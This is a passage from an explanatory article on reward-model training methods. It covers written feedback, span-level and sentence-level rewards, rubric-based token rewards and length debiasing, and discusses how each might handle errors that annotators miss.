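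The study didn't involve text, but an equivalent question for model responses might be "Which response is better for a user who relies on every part of it?" Researchers could test it by inserting an error near the end of a response and checking whether the error reduces the response's votes more under this question than under the usual one.

Developers would also have to decide whose judgement they want. Ordinary users skim, so labels from annotators trained to read everything might measure a response's quality better than they predict how much users will like it.

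### Written feedback and edits

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* project (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also collected written criticism. More than 7,000 annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful a response was, and a separate group then edited responses to address the feedback. Some editors initially ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing, so the project had to redo some of the edits.

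Wang and colleagues kept feedback from only the three annotators who agreed most, as they did for the preference labels, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken. This filter could discard the most important comment. Suppose five annotators each have a 40% chance of noticing a late error. There is a 60% chance that only one or two notice it, in which case the filter would probably keep three who missed it. The chance that at least one notices is 92%, so checking every specific complaint would catch far more errors than keeping only the feedback that agrees.

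Wang and colleagues trained one model to write feedback and another to revise responses. Together, the two raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Arena Hard, an automatically scored set of difficult prompts, from 85.0 to 87.0. They also compared two simpler revising models to test whether the feedback mattered. The one that received feedback scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, and the one that didn't scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without feedback scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. The Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between them are only suggestive.

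In a small human test of a scaled-up version, annotators preferred the revised response for 16 prompts and the original model's for 7, and rated the two about the same for 21. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. These results suggest that specific criticism can improve responses, but they don't show whether a reward model trained on such criticism would give late errors more weight.

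### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, replaced the single label with marks on the text. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, is an early version of the span highlighting that CH-Wang and colleagues later used. Annotators compared an answer with source passages and marked three kinds of problem: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind, then combined them:

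reward at a token = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness − β × log(P(token) / P₀(token))

The formula adds the relevance score at the last token of each part of a sentence, the accuracy score at the last token of each sentence, and the completeness score at the last token of the response. Relevance and accuracy are +1 if the reward model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give the token, and the last term keeps the current model close to the starting model.

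In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence says that it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so the sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 before the completeness score. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score, here −0.35. With separate rewards, a false sentence gets the same penalty wherever it appears, provided the reward model detects it.

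Annotators spent about six minutes per question, whether they were marking one answer for this feedback or comparing all six pairs among four answers for ordinary labels. Wu and colleagues therefore say that this feedback costs no more, but it covers fewer answers in the same time. The answers were also short (reference answers averaged about 65 words), so the method might be much slower for long responses.

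Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. It probably helped that they could check each sentence against the source passages.

The researchers then compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary preference labels, using 200 test questions. The fine-grained model made fewer factual errors. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. When annotators judged overall quality, however, they preferred the fine-grained model in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, with the rest tied. This difference of 61 wins to 49 could easily be chance. The overall judgements may not have reflected improvements that annotators found when they answered the separate questions.

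Developers still have to choose the weights. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter and increased the share of text that the reward model classified as relevant from 43% to 64%. But the share of sentences it classified as accurate fell from 86% to 76%. Penalizing irrelevant text led the model to use the source passages less, which made its answers less accurate.

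### Dividing up a single score

Rewarding each sentence can help even when it adds no information about quality. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used a toxicity detector to train two versions of a small model. One received a single reward for the complete text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous one. Apart from a constant, these sentence rewards add up to the single reward. The single reward reduced the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, but the sentence rewards reduced it to 0.081 because they indicated where the toxic text was.

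Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, apply a similar idea to preference labels. Their reward model scores the response up to the end of each sentence, and each sentence's reward is the change in that score:

reward of sentence i = score of sentences 1 to i − score of sentences 1 to i − 1

The response's total score is a weighted sum of these sentence rewards, and the reward model learns the weights. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel out. For example, if the score starts at 0 and is 1, 3 and 2 after three sentences, the sentence rewards are 1, 2 and −1. They add up to 2, the score that an ordinary reward model would give the full response.

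This reward model scored 2.7 points higher on RewardBench than an ordinary one trained on the same data. A language model trained with its sentence rewards beat one trained with ordinary rewards in 58.5% of comparisons by an AI judge. After a correction for length, the win rate was only 51.4%, which is close to an even split.

However, this method can't recover what annotators noticed, because it uses the same labels as an ordinary reward model. It still can't distinguish a serious error that few annotators notice from a small flaw that everyone sees. Dividing up the score can make training more efficient, but showing that the penalty for an error is too small requires new evidence, from people or a reliable check.

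*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses extra evidence from rules and an AI judge, not from annotators. Each prompt has a list of requirements, and the response passes or fails each one. Another model, trained on an AI's annotations, estimates how relevant each token is to a requirement, from 0 to 1. The token's reward is this relevance multiplied by +1 for a pass or −1 for a fail, then standardised within the response. For example, if a response uses the forbidden word "ride", most of the penalty falls on that word and its neighbours.

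The method increased the share of prompts for which models met every requirement by an average of 2.5 points over the strongest methods that reward only whole responses, and used 8.5% more computing time. The results depended on how the reward was distributed across tokens. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a small Qwen model scored 85.2% when tokens were weighted by estimated relevance, 83.0% when they were weighted equally, and 70.4% when they were weighted randomly.

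But some failures don't occur at any particular place in the response. When a response didn't start with "My Answer:" as required, the relevance scores were low throughout. Missing information causes the same difficulty, and Wu and colleagues scored completeness only for the whole answer.

### Removing surface features during training

The easiest remedies keep the existing labels and correct for surface features during training. A length penalty subtracts points for each extra word. Developers can also use a regression to estimate the effect of length and remove it, as style control does for LMArena's rankings. Both methods can remove something people rightly value, such as the extra tips in the earlier example about saving energy.

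*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared two length corrections with its own method, PFP. The corrections were added to Iterative DPO, in which a language model repeatedly writes new responses, a reward model picks the better ones, and DPO trains on the result. PFP instead builds on SPA, which uses the language model's own preferences to pick the better responses.

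| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative DPO | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 12.2% | 1,689 |
| Iterative DPO with a length term in the loss (R-DPO) | 13.1% | 1,613 |
| SPA | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| PFP | 15.2% | 1,187 |

The length corrections shortened responses by only 1% and 6%, while PFP's responses were about half as long as SPA's. PFP's win rate was one point higher than SPA's, a difference within the margin of error for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

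PFP is meant to keep any one preference from dominating training. GPT-4o guesses which qualities, such as clarity or conciseness, decided each of 10,000 labels. A classifier then assigns qualities to new prompts so that each quality stays as common as it was in the original labels, and the language model receives these qualities as instructions. Over four rounds of training, the model became better at recognising harmless and honest responses, while models trained with two other methods became worse.

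Preserving these qualities can stop a bias from growing, but it doesn't correct a bias that was already in the labels. If annotators gave late errors too little weight, PFP cannot detect this. GPT-4o's guesses may also be wrong, especially because it was told which response had won. The labels in this experiment came from GPT-4, so the results provide little evidence about human annotators.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on counterfactual pairs, labelling the version with more of a feature, such as jargon, as rejected. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and overall performance on RewardBench did not drop much.

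These new labels assume that more of the feature is always worse. That is reasonable for vagueness, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so training a model to always score lists lower could make its scores match human preferences less well. Having people judge the pairs would be safer. Three votes on 100 pairs for each of five features would cost $1,500 to $15,000, at $1 to $10 per vote.

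Pairs like these could also teach a reward model about late errors. A developer could insert a false statement into the last paragraph of a correct response and label the original as chosen. Annotators wouldn't need to notice the error, because the developer knows it is there. If such pairs made up a fifth of the training examples with late errors, the correct response would win 73% of those examples instead of 66%, and the learned penalty would rise from 0.66 to 0.98 points. The developer should also insert a true statement at the same point in the chosen response, as Huang and colleagues did in their test of AI judges.
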